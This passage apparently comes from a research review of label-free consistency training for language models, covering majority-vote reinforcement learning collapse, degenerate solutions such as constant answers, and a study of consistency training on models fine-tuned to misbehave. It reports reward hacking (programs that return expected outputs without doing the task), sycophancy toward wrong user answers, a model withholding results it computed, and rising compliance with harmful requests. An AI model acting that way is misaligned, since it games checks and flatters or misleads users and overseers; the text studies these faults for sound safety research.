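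The gains depend on how accurate the model is before training. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), the same kind of training raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.5% on maths problems, but only from 2.2% to 5.2% on SynLogic's logic puzzles. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, which are the tasks where developers would most like to train without labels.

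### The point of collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) followed majority-vote training for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, sampling 32 answers to each of 16 problems per step, and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. When the training problems came from MATH or older AIME exams, majority-vote training reached the same peak accuracy as training with correct answers. For each of the three training sets, its peak accuracy was roughly double the original model's.

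On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy from training with the vote peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen only about half of the set by the peak. Training with correct answers kept improving accuracy, and the vote's peak was about 75% of the final performance with correct answers. When the vote's accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The model had started producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

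The reward allows this because it only compares answers to the same question. A model can earn the full reward by giving each question its own most common answer, or by giving every question the same answer, which is easier to learn on hard problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Training had taught the model not to report results it could still work out. Both answers earned the full reward because every sample agreed.

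Shafayat and colleagues tried three defences:

- **Early stopping.** They held out 1% of DAPO with its correct answers and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample was enough.
- **Fixed labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model once and trained on those. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, so updating the labels during training had gained little.
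- **Easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model did best, or on which its answers agreed most. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy came close to training with correct answers on the whole set.

The version that selects problems by agreement is the most useful to a developer without labels. It is a filter in the sense used in the previous experiments because it discards the problems where the majority is least likely to be right.

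Training on a small test set did not collapse either. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each problem and accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that once all samples agree, they all get the same reward and the updates stop. With a large dataset, new problems keep pushing the model toward a single answer that fits them all. This is a conjecture, but it would account for the success of test-time training. They also found that such training gave only a modest gain over a vote among 32 answers from the original model, a stronger baseline than single answers.

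Work from 2026 mostly tries to make the vote more reliable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes two such methods. TTRL-Guard intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the vote, and Co-Rewarding adds agreement across related questions and a slowly updated teacher like the one in Mean Teacher. The survey concludes that these safeguards reduce confirmation bias, but that the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

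*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check the model's solutions. For Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on three maths tests was 23.0% before training, 45.9% with the plain vote and 48.8% with the checks. The checks made almost no difference on the easiest MATH-500 problems but improved on the plain vote by 4.3% on the hardest. The voting table predicts this, because an outside check matters most where the majority is often wrong.

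### Four degenerate solutions

Giving every question the same answer is one of four ways to score well on a consistency objective without becoming more accurate, and each way needs a different defence.

| Degenerate solution | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | "Yes" to every X-ray question, or 0 to every science question | A few labels, pseudo-labels from a fixed copy of the model, or a relation such as negation that requires different answers |
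| Refusal or vagueness | "It depends" for every wording | No reward for refusals, and a check on how often the model commits to an answer |
| Shared misconception | Cusco for every wording | Evidence from outside the model, such as labels, trusted documents or a tool |
| Loss of diversity | 60% Lima and 40% Cusco becomes 100% Lima | Stopping early, or keeping the original model to measure doubt |

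A constant answer is the easiest to notice, even without labels, because unrelated questions get identical replies. Vagueness is harder to notice because a vague answer may be true. In *Naive self-supervised approaches to truthful AI*, ryan_greenblatt (2021) proposed an early scheme in which one copy of a model judges whether another copy's answers are truthful, and training rewards the answers it approves. He expected little improvement and thought the model would probably learn to write in a style that looked more truthful to itself.

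Training can make a model's answers both less diverse and more accurate. If "Lima" was the model's most common answer, always answering "Lima" is an improvement. Before training, though, answering "Cusco" 40% of the time indicated some uncertainty, which a filter based on agreement could have used. After training, the model agrees with itself on every question, including those it gets wrong, so agreement no longer carries information.

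The shared misconception is the most serious of the four because no defence that relies on the model alone, including labels from a fixed copy, catches it.

### Consistency training on models that misbehave

A model can misbehave consistently, just as it can consistently give a wrong answer. If a model flatters users in every context, training it to agree with itself should preserve the flattery, while a fault that comes and goes might disappear. Africa and Mani call this the consistency non-neutrality hypothesis, and tested it on 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The ICML website lists the same study as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*.

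They started from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and induced four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** the model games the test, for example by writing a program that returns the expected outputs without doing the task.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on risky financial advice makes the model harmful on unrelated subjects too.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
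- **Sycophancy:** the model trains on about 20 sums in which the user's answer is right and the model confirms it, and then confirms wrong answers as well.

Each faulty model then went through consistency training, and the researchers compared its rate of misbehaviour before and after. Two of the seven methods were bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and activation consistency training (ACT). In the other five, the model wrote its own replies to new prompts and trained on them:

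- Self-confidence samples three replies and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average probability.
- Diverse decoding produces three replies by different sampling procedures, and a separate small model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency keeps a reply only if it matches the model's answer when it reasons step by step or replies in a structured format.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
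- Self-rewarding has the model score its reply from 0 to 5, and puts the score at the front of the training text.

The paper reports 602 runs, but its appendix tables add up to 682. The tables list 80 runs each for BCT and ACT, while the main text lists 80 for both together, which accounts for the difference. The table below uses the appendix figures and the paper's results for BCT and ACT. It shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Plain self-training is a control in which the model trains on its single most likely reply to each prompt, with no selection.

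| Training | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 76.1% | 18.0% | 40.3% | 77.6% |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
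| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Plain self-training | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

Across the seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Spurious correlation fell in half of them, the rate expected by chance. Sycophancy fell in only 25%, so consistency training usually made it worse. Individual results varied widely. Self-confidence, for example, raised sycophancy by 4.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

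The large reductions from ACT and BCT may not be improvements, because the models may have lost the ability to game a test along with the ability to answer exam questions. One appendix table puts their MMLU accuracy at 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, compared with about 52% after the other five methods and 25% from guessing. That table is doubtful, though, because a second table, which breaks down the same 482 runs of the other five methods by model, implies an average of 33% rather than 52%.

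### Why sycophancy rose

Two of the five self-labelling methods, self-confidence and diverse decoding, keep the highest-scoring of several replies. Africa and Mani prove that this increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring replies are more likely to be misbehaving, and reduces it if they are less likely to be. In the first case, choosing from more replies never makes the increase smaller.

For example, suppose half of a model's replies score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring replies are sycophantic but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random reply is sycophantic half the time. The highest-scoring of three random replies comes from the high-scoring half seven times in eight, so it is sycophantic 57.5% of the time.

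In the experiments, η usually varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores, so selection should have had little effect. On reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B, keeping a single reply worked about as well as choosing among up to 16. Plain self-training also reduced reward hacking in 70% of its runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Much of the benefit seems to come from training on self-written text rather than from consistency. Diverse decoding, ACT and BCT reduced reward hacking more than plain self-training did.

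Plain self-training did not raise average sycophancy, but four of the five self-labelling methods did. Africa and Mani conclude that selection and refinement cause the rise, but the evidence is thin. In matched comparisons, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than plain self-training (p = 0.042, uncorrected for multiple tests). Plain self-training also used the most likely reply, while most of the other methods sampled at random. η was also nearly flat for sycophancy, so picking the highest score can't explain much of the increase.

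Their broader explanation is that sycophancy is a stable habit and reward hacking is not. They compared 8B and 70B models' replies to the same prompts and found that the KL divergence was about ten times higher for reward hacking. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking replies contained various tricks. In terms of premise 2, consistency training reduces errors that vary and increases errors that agree.

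The result seems to contradict Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues, who used BCT and ACT to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic and so make good targets. Africa and Mani's own models were already sycophantic, and they say many of the targets were too. This explanation fits the general rule that training spreads whatever the target contains, but it is less convincing for their own example, a clean prompt that asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion to agree with. MMLU accuracy also fell, so the models may have become worse at arithmetic and therefore less able to correct the user.

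The starting model mattered in other ways. On average over the five self-labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. The researchers suspect that larger models hack more coherently, which would make the behaviour more stable. The reversal in reward hacking is tentative because there was only one random seed per model. Still, it means that a safety check on a small model can't replace one on the model a developer plans to release.

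Sycophancy also rose in a further test where a separate reward model picked the best of several replies, a common step in training commercial models. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, but sycophancy fell in only 2, though its average rise was just 1.5 points. An outside judge can correct a fault only if it penalises it, and this one evidently didn't penalise sycophancy.

Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests. Lower scores are safer. After consistency training, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the appendix reverses the scale and describes the rise as restored safety, but the figure caption and the main text treat it as harmful compliance. The starting score is so close to zero that the fine-tuned models may have been unable to give useful replies to these requests,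 and consistency training may have restored some of that ability. A developer who measured only reward hacking would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in harmful compliance.
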